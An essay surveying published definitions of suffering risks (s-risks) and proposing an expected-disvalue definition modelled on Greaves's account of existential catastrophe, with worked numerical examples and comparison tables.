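# Defining suffering risks without assuming one theory of value

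## What are suffering risks, and how have they been defined?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. The idea comes from a small literature on the long-term future. Writers in this field worry that if astronomical numbers of sentient beings (beings that can feel) one day exist, a great many of them might live in misery. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with more or less coining the term in a 2013 essay.

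In 2017, Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, introduced the idea of s-risks to a conference audience with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, which he retells in the Center's *S-risks*. Matt's job is to persuade human minds that run on computers to work as virtual butlers. When one of these minds, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up time for her so that she lives through many months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel did not count this as an s-risk because it happens to one person, but it would become one if a vast population of such minds went through the same thing. Another standard example, which doesn't involve digital minds, is the spread of wildlife to other planets, where most of the animals would presumably die before they were old enough to breed, as most do on Earth.

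Daniel's case for concern rests on the premise that suffering is undesirable, other things being equal, which he expected every plausible value system to accept. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, likewise call the prevention of s-risks a common interest of many value systems. People can act on a common interest more easily if they agree which risks fall under it, and to agree they need a definition that doesn't presuppose one party's theory of value. Most of the published definitions were written for other purposes, and their wordings differ in ways that matter for this one.

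### Some vocabulary from value theory

Disvalue is whatever makes an outcome worse in itself, as opposed to the absence of something good. A lifeless planet, for example, has no joy but contains nothing bad. Daniel defines disvalue less exactly, as features "we'd like to avoid no matter what", but he makes the same distinction when he contrasts extinction, which removes everything valuable, with outcomes that also contain a lot of disvalue.

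What is bad for a particular person or animal depends on one's theory of welfare, an account of what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. According to hedonism, only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, are good for an individual whether or not that individual wants or enjoys them. Greta's months alone are bad for her on all three theories. A hedonist would cite how they feel to her, and a desire theorist would cite her wish to get out. An objective-list theorist can also cite her loss of freedom and company, and presumably still would if she had stopped minding.

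An axiology is a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse. A pluralist axiology, or value pluralism, holds that there are several basic goods or bads that cannot be reduced to one. A pluralist might hold that suffering, inequality and rights violations each make the world worse in their own right, so knowing everything about the suffering in an outcome would not be enough to determine how bad it is.

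Aggregation means combining the harms and benefits of different individuals into one overall assessment, and the simplest way to do it is to add them up. Under aggregative utilitarianism, the right act is the one that maximizes the total of everyone's welfare. Sotala and Gloor note that in the classical form, good and bad are symmetrical, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Other methods of aggregation take the average instead of the total, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Many people also limit how far harms can be added, because they think that no number of minor pains is worse than an instant of torture.

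Expected value is a way to assess a prospect when nobody knows which outcome will follow. Rozas (2023), in a *Review of the book* *Avoiding the Worst* by Tobias Baumann, gives the simplest version: multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. With several possible outcomes one does this for each and adds the results. Expected disvalue is the same calculation for the bad:

expected disvalue = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

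Here p is the probability of each outcome and d its disvalue. Baumann, according to Rozas, puts the probability of s-risks at no lower than 0.001. At exactly that probability, a catastrophe with a disvalue of one billion units would add one million units to the total, the same as a certain loss of one million. These units are invented, and a large part of the difficulty is whether rival theories could share any such scale. Rozas states the rule in terms of net value, the good in an outcome minus the bad. Using gross disvalue, which leaves out the good, can give a very different answer for a future with a great deal of both.

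### The definitions in order

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originates on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition groups extinction with outcomes full of suffering, although many value systems rank extinction as the lesser evil. They proposed the new term so that suffering risks could be treated separately.

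Althaus and Gloor's essay, *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, first appeared in September 2016 and was last edited in August 2019. People who cited it in the early years said it defined suffering risks as events that cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth up to now. The current page defines them differently. A bibliography entry for Althaus and Gloor (2019) still has an older abstract with the phrase "astronomical quantities of suffering", where the abstract on the page now has "cosmically significant amounts". A citation to "Althaus and Gloor (2016)" can therefore refer to either definition.

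Daniel's talk of 2017 has the fullest explanation of the early concept. He borrowed two dimensions from Bostrom. Scope is the number of individuals that a risk would affect, from one person up to everyone alive and all future generations. Severity is how bad the outcome would be for one affected individual. A fatal car crash has personal scope and what Bostrom calls terminal severity. Torture for the rest of one's life, with no chance of escape, has the same scope but is arguably worse than the crash. Daniel placed s-risks at the far end of both dimensions. In his definition an adverse outcome would cause "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", and he spelled out the scale as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". For the severity he had a familiar comparison: about as bad as factory farming, with a larger scope. (He also presented s-risks as a subclass of existential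 risks, which others dispute.)

The definition in Sotala and Gloor's journal article of the same year is almost word for word Daniel's, with "astronomical" in place of "cosmic". They add an argument that outcomes can be more severe than terminal. They call this severity "hellish", a label Bostrom had included on his 2013 chart without placing any outcome under it. Their evidence that individuals can suffer fates worse than death includes a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom judged incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed to be worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor concede that the patients were judging prospective conditions rather than reporting from experience, and they cite voluntary euthanasia as firmer evidence. They then extend the argument from individuals to civilisations. To support "astronomical", they cite estimates of 10^25 minds around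 a single star and of tens of millions of galaxies within reach. If even a small fraction of such a population lived in hellish conditions, the suffering would far exceed that of Earth's entire history.

These definitions are absolute in that they set the threshold by comparison with all suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced this with a relative definition. It now defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", by which Althaus and Gloor mean "significant relative to expected future suffering". A further clause restricts the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, because the universe may contain far more suffering than anyone can influence, and an event should not be excluded merely because it is small compared with that total.

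In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018, last updated 2021), Gloor also uses the relative definition and explains its practical point with an example. Suppose that in 10% of possible futures things carry on exactly as today, with all suffering confined to Earth, and that in another 10% space colonisation goes very wrong and fills the galaxy with suffering. Cutting the probability of the galactic disaster by a single percentage point would reduce suffering vastly more than turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise. On this approach, an event's importance depends on its share of the suffering at stake, not on how it compares with the suffering in Earth's history.

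An event can meet either threshold without meeting the other. Let all suffering on Earth so far be one unit, and suppose that the future holds a million units in expectation. An event that causes a hundred units vastly exceeds all past suffering on Earth, so it is an s-risk by the absolute definition. But it is only a ten-thousandth of the expected total, which few people would call significant. Suppose instead that the future will probably be short and holds half a unit in expectation. An event that causes 0.3 units is plainly significant relative to that total, although it is smaller than what has already happened. The word "cosmically" should presumably exclude the second case, but Althaus and Gloor explain only "significant". A relative threshold also changes whenever expectations about the future change.

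The relative definition does not include the word "severe". Judging by early citations, the 2016 version didn't either, so the word seems to have first appeared in the two 2017 definitions and later disappeared. The page for Daniel's talk now opens with the relative definition, as though that were the subject of the talk, but some paragraphs later Daniel gives the absolute one, which includes "severe", so two people could quote the same page in good faith and be using different concepts.

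In the same 2018 text, Gloor introduces a wider term, downside risks, for events that would bring about disvalue, "including things other than suffering", at "cosmically significant scales". He wanted to include moral views for which inequality or the violation of preferences is a serious evil in itself. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes an earlier version of the definition that ends "at vastly unprecedented scales". Gloor thus changed the comparison from the past to the future, as the Center on Long-Term Risk did in its definition of s-risks.

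Not everyone adopted that definition. The Center for Reducing Suffering, the other research group that concentrates on s-risks, has used a simpler one, "suffering on an astronomical scale", with no severity condition or benchmark. The wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, keeps the absolute threshold but replaces "severe" with "intense" and requires the suffering to be in the far future. Baumann's 2022 book, as Knutsson quotes it, defines s-risks as "scenarios that involve severe suffering on an astronomical scale" and again uses Earth's past as the benchmark.

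Rozas criticises Baumann's definition by imagining a universe full of beings whose lives are amazing except that each of them feels a very mild unpleasant sensation for some minutes. With enough beings, total suffering reaches astronomical levels, and Rozas concludes that Baumann would have to call this future a very serious s-risk. This conclusion follows from Rozas's paraphrase of the definition, in which s-risks involve "astronomical amounts of total suffering", but not from the sentence Knutsson quotes, which specifies severe suffering. A mild sensation isn't severe suffering, however many beings have it. The example does count against definitions that leave severity out, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk's current one.

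Rozas also objects that the threshold is both vague and too high. A finger that someone might hurt tomorrow is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering across the galaxy clearly is, but he sees no exact point where one kind of case becomes the other. He thinks it wrong to exclude the development of industrial animal farming. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more a year since 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that the rise of factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Whether the threshold excludes it depends partly on what "so far" means. If the benchmark includes everything up to the present, no past event can exceed it, because the suffering from that event is already part of the total. If the benchmark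 stops when the event begins, factory farming might at least come close. None of the absolute definitions specifies which benchmark applies.

Rozas would set a lower threshold, counting as an s-risk any future scenario that might lead to "substantial amounts of suffering". In a footnote, he offers an alternative definition, scenarios that are "highly disvaluable in expectation", which he calls "more neutral concerning pluralist axiologies". This is the only published wording that defines s-risks by expected disvalue.

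DiGiovanni adopts Althaus and Gloor's relative definition, but his explanations differ from it. He describes s-risks as cases where large numbers of future beings undergo "intense involuntary" suffering. This restores a severity condition and adds a requirement that the suffering be involuntary, which would seem to exclude hardship that someone freely accepts. His summary also compares the suffering with "the scale of the long-term future as a whole" rather than with expected future suffering. The two benchmarks give different results in one of Althaus and Gloor's examples, where an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Althaus and Gloor count this as an s-risk, though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. DiGiovanni was probably paraphrasing the definition rather than amending it, but a reader who took his summary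 literally would exclude a case that Althaus and Gloor include.

The most recent treatment, Knutsson (2025), follows Baumann in returning to the absolute wording. Knutsson asks the reader to imagine a world about as terrible as a world could be, with relentless torment on an astronomical scale, and then to make it at least slightly less terrible, so that somewhat fewer beings suffer or they suffer somewhat less. The result still counts as an s-risk. He leaves open how much less terrible the world can become before it stops counting.

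| Definition | What counts as bad | Must it be severe? | Benchmark | What an s-risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, essay by Althaus and Gloor, current wording | Suffering | No | Expected future suffering that people can influence | Risk of an event |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, body of Daniel's talk (2017) | Suffering | Yes | All suffering on Earth so far | Risk with an adverse outcome |
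| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Suffering | Yes | All suffering on Earth so far | Risk with an adverse outcome |
| Gloor (2018), "downside risks" | Disvalue of any kind | No | By analogy, expected future disvalue | Event |
| ignoranceprior and colleagues | Suffering in the far future | Yes ("intense") | All suffering on Earth so far | Risk |
| Baumann (2022), adopted by Knutsson (2025) | Suffering | Yes | All suffering on Earth so far | Scenario |
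| Center on Long-Term Risk, guide by DiGiovanni (2023) | Suffering ("involuntary" in the explanation) | Only in the explanation ("intense") | In the summary, the long-term future as a whole | Risk of an event |
| Rozas (2023), preferred wording | Suffering | No | None ("substantial") | Scenario |
| Rozas (2023), footnote | Disvalue | No | None ("highly disvaluable") | Scenario |

The last column distinguishes a risk from the thing that might happen because the difference affects where probabilities enter, even though conflating the two is harmless in ordinary talk. If an s-risk is a fully described scenario, it has a disvalue and a separate probability. Expected disvalue applies to something that could still turn out in several ways, such as an event with uncertain consequences or a policy. Rozas's footnote combines "scenarios" with "in expectation", so he must mean scenarios described loosely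 enough to leave several outcomes open.

The term "suffering risk" has also been criticized as unclear. Someone who hears "existential risk" for the first time can work out that existence is at stake, but nothing in "suffering risk" indicates that the suffering has to be astronomical. Reserving the phrase for astronomical suffering also leaves no ordinary term for a risk of serious but smaller suffering. One suggestion for the smaller kind is "catastrophic suffering risk", but then a catastrophic suffering risk would, oddly, be less bad than a plain one. A partial answer is that the exact boundary matters less here than it does for existential risks. Extinction is irreversible, but nothing comparable happens when an amount of suffering passes a threshold, so a risk just below the threshold calls for much the same response as one just above it.

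### Neutral about what?

"Neutral between theories of value" could mean at least three things, and the published definitions do well on some and badly on others.

A definition of suffering risks can be neutral about what counts as bad, though all except two of those in the table count only suffering. Rival theories of value still overlap heavily here. Sotala and Gloor observe that minds in enormous suffering are probably not flourishing, probably have unsatisfied preferences, and probably lack much of what objective list theories count as good. But definitions that count only suffering are not neutral, because they leave out the concern of someone who thinks vast inequality or mass violation of rights would be terrible even without suffering. Gloor's downside risks and Rozas's footnote allow for that concern.

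Another kind of neutrality concerns how bads combine across individuals. When we say that an outcome would exceed all suffering on Earth so far, we treat suffering as a quantity that can be totaled over billions of human and animal lives. Aggregative utilitarians already do this. Someone who denies that many small pains ever add up to a great one either can't make the comparison or has to make it another way, such as by counting only the victims of severe suffering. The severity condition helps such a person somewhat by keeping small pains out of the total, but it doesn't help someone who objects to totals of any kind.

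The standard definitions are also neutral about how bad weighs against good, because they set a threshold for suffering and leave happiness out. Althaus and Gloor define a normative exchange rate as the amount of happiness that, according to one's values, can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. People differ enormously over this rate, and some hold that no amount of happiness could counterbalance the worst suffering. Knutsson confirms that writers on the subject generally include mixed outcomes, provided that the severe suffering in them is vast. Some people use "suffering risk" more narrowly, for suffering great enough to make the value of the whole future negative. They need an exchange rate to apply this definition, so two people with different rates will disagree about which futures qualify even if they agree on every fact about who suffers and how much.

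A definition may be neutral in one of these ways but not the others. Anyone who uses Sotala and Gloor's definition must treat suffering as the relevant bad and have some way of totalling it, but needs no view about how much happiness would make up for it. Gloor's definition of downside risks allows any bad to be filled in, but the user still has to make sense of disvalue at a cosmic "scale", which again seems to require a total. Rozas recommends "highly disvaluable in expectation" for its neutrality, by which he means neutrality about what is bad. To calculate the expectation, someone must still assign a value to each outcome, and so must decide how the misery of many beings affects that value and whether their joys offset it.

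## Can a suffering risk be defined by expected disvalue?

Rozas suggested "highly disvaluable in expectation" in a footnote but did not develop it. Writers on existential risk have worked out the same idea in more detail, but they apply it to the loss of good things. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By value they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so a hedonist and a pluralist can both use the definition.

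Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of most expected value because Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Denying that this is an existential catastrophe would be odd, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent a regime with no escape. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so the takeover doesn't meet Bostrom's definition. Expected value avoids this problem because it comes in degrees. Most of it is lost when the regime takes over. If the chance of escape later vanishes, most of the remainder is lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential catastrophe.

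S-risks could be defined by replacing the loss of expected value in this definition with an increase in expected disvalue. But the words "expected" and "causes" would still be unclear. An expectation depends on whose probabilities one uses, and it is hard to say what it means to cause a change in an expectation. Greaves (2023) goes through the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and most of her choices also apply to suffering.

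### Judging an event in advance

Greaves first rejects definitions in terms of human extinction, because they leave out similarly bad outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. She then considers a definition that mentions value but not expectations. On this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody can be sure at the time whether an event meets this definition. For example, people who have just lived through a totalitarian takeover don't know whether the regime will last.

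Trivial acts can also count as existential catastrophes in hindsight. Helping someone across the road may slightly change which people are later born, and so lead to a permanent dictatorship after a century. Greaves finds this classification only "arguably a little strange", because it doesn't follow that anyone should have spent resources on preventing the help. Beforehand, refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

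Counting only the harm within an event, as we do when we count the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude the road crossing, but it would also exclude the standard examples, since nearly everything that makes extinction or a permanent dictatorship so bad comes afterwards. The harm from s-risks also comes mostly afterwards. If people spread wildlife to other planets, for example, launching the spacecraft need not hurt any animals.

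Using expected disvalue solves this more neatly. An event then counts as a suffering risk because of the outcomes it makes probable, so the road crossing doesn't qualify, even if its consequences happen to be bad.

Greaves uses expected value for concreteness, and says that anyone who prefers another theory of choice under risk can substitute that theory's measure of how good a prospect is. A risk-averse person, for instance, might give extra weight to the worst outcomes. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, argues that risk-averse people and people who use expected value can agree that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. A probability p of 6.5 billion deaths is then at least as bad as the certain death of 6.5 billion × p people. This helps less with a definition that uses fractions, because risk aversion makes the rest of the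 future look worse as well as the event in question, so the fraction could go up or down.

### Whose probabilities?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves points out that this is a problem if the laws of physics are deterministic, because the actual future then had a probability of 1 all along and no event ever changes the expected value of anything. She thinks there are also objective chances at a higher level of description, such as the one-half chance that a coin lands heads. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even" might be about a chance of this kind. But then somebody has to choose the level of description, and chemistry, psychology and social science may give different probabilities.

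She prefers evidential probabilities, which depend on how strongly the evidence available to a person at a given time supports each possibility. If a definition of s-risks uses them, two people who agree completely about values but have different evidence can disagree about whether something is an s-risk without either being mistaken.

### What an event brings about

Greaves treats "bringing about" as an operation on probabilities, in which one supposes that an event happens and works out how probable everything else would then be. This avoids a problem with the simpler definition, on which an event brings about disvalue if expected disvalue rises when the event occurs. If the probabilities are evidential, that definition fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to have evidence on which expected disvalue could be higher.

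The familiar way to do this is conditioning, which means discarding every possible world in which the event does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Greaves tests it with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. The question is whether it would be another catastrophe if the public found out.

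Suppose the future will contain 1,000 units of disvalue if the dictatorship is permanent and 10 if it isn't. On the public's evidence, there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and if it is, there is an even chance that the public will find out. Expected disvalue is then 109 units. It is 1,000 if the public discovers that the dictatorship is permanent, and about 62 if there is no such discovery. Comparing these conditional expectations, the discovery seems to add 938 units, but the public has only learned about the catastrophe, which happened when the dictatorship took over.

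Counterfactual imaging gives the answer Greaves wants. It takes the probability of each possible world in which the public doesn't find out and moves it to worlds in which they do, according to how likely each of those worlds would have been if the public had found out. Learning that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. So if the regime is temporary in the original world, it is still temporary in the new one, where the public has seen misleading evidence. Expected disvalue is 109 units with or without the discovery, so the difference is zero. Causal decision theorists also use imaging to separate what an action causes from what it is merely a sign of.

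Greaves doesn't rule out conditioning. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to waste effort on preventing it, because any way of making bad news about the regime less likely would also make good news less likely. For s-risks, though, it seems worth distinguishing discoveries that raise expected suffering from events that cause suffering. If scientists established that insects feel intense pain, expected suffering given that discovery would be far higher than before, even though the discovery itself would not have hurt any insects.

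Greaves's final definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent, a condition that a definition of s-risks should drop. She adds it because of an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an enormous number of people in the 21st century and tortures them throughout their lives. They outnumber the people expected to live from 2200 onwards, but they have no descendants, and after 2200 things return to normal. Greaves thinks one might want to exclude this case to focus on the losses people actually worry about, which would last for the whole future. But it is a central case of an s-risk, even though it is brief.

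### The parallel definition

Let D be the expected disvalue of the future, D(E) the expected disvalue if an event E happens, and D(not-E) the expected disvalue if it doesn't. Then E is a suffering catastrophe if

[D(E) − D(not-E)] ÷ D ≥ α

where α is the smallest fraction that counts as large. Greaves says of her own α that 90% or 50% would be reasonable, and that some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague. "Disvalue" is a blank for the user's theory of value to fill, provided that the theory can give each outcome a finite amount. A theory on which some suffering outweighs any amount of milder suffering may not be able to.

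An s-risk is a risk of such an event. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses "suffering catastrophe" for the realisation of an s-risk. People often call the event itself an s-risk, which is harmless as long as they don't also require the event to be likely.

In Secret lock-in, it matters whether one calculates D(E) and D(not-E) by conditioning or by imaging. In most of the examples below, E is a sign only of things it causes, so both methods give the same numbers.

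### Probability times size

"Expected disvalue" can be read in an everyday or a statistical sense, and the two give nearly opposite results for improbable events. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* illustrates the difference with an experiment that has a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. In everyday language, we expect the experiment to kill nobody, because that is the most likely outcome. The statistical expectation is the probability of the catastrophe times the number of people alive, which is six billion in the paper's example. Expected deaths are well below one only if the probability is far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

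For an event E with probability p, the corresponding quantity is p × [D(E) − D(not-E)], the part of the expected total that E accounts for. Suppose E has a probability of one in a trillion and would add a million units of disvalue to a future that otherwise holds one unit. By the parallel definition, E is a suffering catastrophe, because D(E) exceeds D(not-E) by about a million times D. But its probability times its size is only a millionth of a unit, so by that measure E is not an s-risk.

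Rozas's phrase "highly disvaluable in expectation" fits either reading, and so, it seems, does the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition. In an online exchange about the Center's definition, a defender claimed that s-risks would always be a top priority for people focused on long-term suffering, as long as something could be done about them. A reader objected that they would also have to be likely enough, and suggested that likelihood is not part of the definition. The defender agreed that this was probably the best way to think of it, but added that probabilities might enter anyway, because one can only tell whether a source of suffering is significant by comparing its probability times magnitude and severity with that of other sources. He did not think the definition was rigorous enough to settle the matter.

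Including probability in the definition would help keep far-fetched events from counting as s-risks just because they would be terrible, which would make the term a better guide to what deserves attention. But if an s-risk had to be likely, one that people made improbable would no longer be an s-risk, and we couldn't say that the risk still exists but is now small. It seems better to classify E by the difference between D(E) and D(not-E), and to use probability times size when deciding how much to do about it.

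### An event that is almost certain

The parallel definition compares E with not-E. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead compare the expectation before an event with the expectation after it, and Greaves's formula likewise compares the prior expectation with the expectation given the event. The parallel definition departs from these because of a problem raised in the comments on a 2018 post, in which the Effective Altruism Foundation, which then ran the Foundational Research Institute, announced a fund for work on s-risks. A member of the Center posted the new relative definition there, and a commenter pointed out that one natural interpretation of it fails when an event is virtually certain.

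Suppose that E has a probability of 0.999999999, and that the future holds 1,000 units of disvalue if E happens and 1 unit if it doesn't. Expected disvalue is already about 1,000 units before E happens, and it rises by only about a millionth of a unit when E happens. Yet E is responsible for almost all the disvalue in the future, because there would be 999 fewer units without it, which is 99.9% of the expected total.

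A little algebra explains the gap. The prior expectation is an average of the two cases, D = p × D(E) + (1 − p) × D(not-E), and it follows that

D(E) − D = (1 − p) × [D(E) − D(not-E)].

However bad E is, the factor 1 − p shrinks the result to nothing as E approaches certainty.

Greaves accepts a result like this for existential catastrophes. If a bad outcome is already very probable, she says, it is "close to being simply the status quo" and does not count as a catastrophe. She is more troubled by catastrophes that have already happened. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence available in 2023 already includes it, so supposing that it happened changes nothing. One of her answers is that the dictatorship was a catastrophe relative to the evidence before 2010. Another is that philosophers of science face the same puzzle about evidence known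 before the theory it supports, and that whatever solves their puzzle will probably solve this one.

The comparison with not-E also works when E is certain, but only with imaging. Not-E then has a probability of zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Imaging still gives an answer, because one can ask how things would have gone if the takeover had not happened.

### An event whose rivals become more likely

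The same commenter noticed a feature of the relative definition that remains even when E is compared with not-E. Suppose that only two bad events can happen, and that they are independent. The smaller would cause 100 units of disvalue and has a probability of 0.5. The larger would cause 10,000 units but has a probability of only 0.0001. They contribute 50 units and 1 unit to the expected total, respectively. The smaller event's 100 units are about twice that total of 51, so it easily qualifies as a suffering risk.

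Then new evidence raises the probability of the larger event to 0.5. The expected total is now 5,050 units, and 100 units is about 2% of that. The smaller event no longer qualifies, although it is as likely as before and would hurt just as many beings as badly.

The table gives the results of four possible measures in these cases. All figures are multiples of the expected total except those in the last column, which are multiples of the disvalue expected from everything other than the event.

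| Event | Rise above the prior expectation | Difference from not-E | Probability times size | Difference, relative to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain event | 0.000000001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 999 |
| Smaller event, larger one improbable | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 100 |
| Smaller event, larger one at 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Larger event at 0.0001 | 196 | 196 | 0.02 | 200 |

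The measure in the last column is the commenter's own suggestion. It handles the almost certain event, perhaps more intuitively than the comparison with the full total, because E no longer inflates the amount it is compared with. But it doesn't solve the problem with the smaller event, whose result still falls from 100 to 0.02 when the larger event becomes likely.

The Center's restriction to suffering that people can influence helps in some cases. If nobody can influence the larger event, its suffering drops out of the total, so learning about it doesn't change whether the smaller event is an s-risk. If people can influence both events, the restriction doesn't help. It also makes s-risk status depend on what people are able to do, so a new technology could turn an event that nobody could influence into an s-risk without changing how bad it would be.

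Replacing D with a fixed amount, such as all suffering on Earth so far, would remove the dependence on credences, but it would also bring back the absolute definition. The Center abandoned that definition partly because it classed a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches as an s-risk, which put many readers off. Some users of the Center's definition require an event to pass both the absolute and the relative test, but the smaller event could still fail the relative test and stop counting as an s-risk.

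Perhaps the dependence is tolerable. "Significant" is a comparative word, and a debt that is large for a household is small for a government. People who use the term to pick out the problems that matter most for reducing suffering may want their list to change when they learn of something a hundred times worse. But this would not make preventing the smaller event less worthwhile, because cutting its probability by one percentage point still reduces expected disvalue by one unit, however likely the larger event is.

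Another weakness of a relative definition is that its results depend on how we divide the future into events. Suppose the only disasters ahead are a thousand equally bad ones, all certain to happen. Each makes up a thousandth of the total expected disvalue, so none qualifies as a suffering risk, but if we describe them as a single event, that event makes up the whole total and does qualify.

One way around this comes from an earlier reply in the thread under the Effective Altruism Foundation's post, where a member of the Foundation suggested reserving "s-risk" for the few per cent of scenarios that most of the future's expected suffering comes from. Each scenario describes how the whole future goes, so a future with a thousand disasters would count as one scenario. The suggestion assumes that s-risks are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. In *Cause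 prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor calls a power law, which has this property, a plausible but tentative model of how likely and how severe s-risks are.

### What would happen instead?

Gloor's example of two futures shows both the appeal of a relative definition and a problem with "not-E". Each future has a probability of 10%. One is "business as usual" on Earth, and the other is "astronomical suffering" across the galaxy, where 90% of the population suffers at medium intensity and the other 10% at strong or unbearable intensity.

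Gloor gives no totals, so suppose business as usual contains one unit of suffering, the galactic disaster a million, and the remaining 80% of futures none. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of suffering in expectation. Moving one percentage point of probability from the galactic disaster to business as usual would prevent about 10,000. The exact figures hardly matter, since the second intervention prevents more suffering whenever the disaster contains more than eleven times as much as business as usual.

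The parallel definition gives the right result for the galactic disaster, whose suffering is about ten times the expected total of 100,000 units. Business as usual is a harder case, because the definition counts it as an enormous reduction in suffering. If it happens, the future holds one unit. If it doesn't, the remaining possibilities, including the galactic disaster, become slightly more likely, and the expected total rises to about 111,000 units. The result is correct in a sense, because a civilisation that stays on Earth can't ruin the galaxy. But Gloor compares business as usual with a paradise it could be turned into, and there the difference is a single unit.

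So someone who applies the definition has to decide what would happen if E did not. The right alternative is the future that would have come about in E's place, as imaging specifies, but that future depends on what would have prevented E. If E is business as usual, better politics might have led to a paradise instead, whereas a reckless space programme might have led to the disaster. The alternative is usually clearer for a specific event, such as a war or a takeover.

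### Units and the zero point

People who disagree about value are unlikely to share a unit of disvalue. The parallel definition doesn't require a shared unit, because it uses a ratio. If one person's numbers are all a thousand times larger than another's, the factor of a thousand cancels and the ratio is the same. But this only removes differences in scale. If one person thinks an hour of torture is ten times as bad as an hour of toothache and another thinks it is ten thousand times as bad, changing the units won't reconcile them.

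The fraction does, however, depend on the choice of zero point. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Suppose we add 9,000 units to the disvalue of every outcome in the case of the almost certain event. The difference between E and not-E is still 999 units, but the expected total is now about 10,000, so the fraction falls from 99.9% to about 10%. E may therefore no longer qualify, even though all comparisons between outcomes are unchanged.

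Gross disvalue has an obvious zero, an outcome that contains nothing bad. Net disvalue subtracts the good, so its zero is where good and bad balance, and people with different values will put that point in different places.

Greaves avoids the need for a zero by making the denominator a difference as well. She measures the value of humanity's future by how much value would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A constant that one adds to every outcome then cancels out below the line as well as above it. The definition of s-risks could do the same, with a baseline X in which all sentient life that originated on Earth comes to a painless end today:

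[D(E) − D(not-E)] ÷ [D − D(X)] ≥ α

The denominator is now the disvalue the future is expected to add. If this is gross disvalue, it should be positive for anyone who expects the future to contain anything bad. If it is net disvalue, it is negative for anyone who expects the future to be good on balance, and the fraction then has the wrong sign. Greaves's own definition has a similar limitation, because it picks out very bad events only on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She notes that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to accept that assumption. They would need another benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

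### What if the expectation does not exist?

All of this assumes that D is a number. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that it may not be, at least for people who add up the value of all lives, whenever and wherever they occur, and rank prospects by expected value.

The simplest example of the problem is the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the outcome has a value of 2. If it takes two, the value is −2, then 8/3, then −4, and so on, with the sign alternating and the amounts growing. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … The terms can be made to add up to any number by changing their order. Since nothing about the game favours one order, the game has no expected value. Excluding infinite values does not help, because every outcome has a finite value.

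Anyone is unlikely to play the Pasadena game with the future, and Wilkinson accepts that we might know nobody will. His main argument uses a model of the distant future in which life spreads through space in clusters. These become so isolated that a calamity in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster can die out or found new clusters, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total amount of life then has a probability distribution with very heavy tails. For large amounts v, the probability density falls roughly in proportion to 1/v^1.5. To calculate the expected amount, we multiply the density by v and sum over all amounts. The product falls only as 1/√v, so the sum grows without limit. Wilkinson also supposes that the average life might be good or bad. The good outcomes then contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad outcomes contribute minus infinity, so the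 expected value is undefined.

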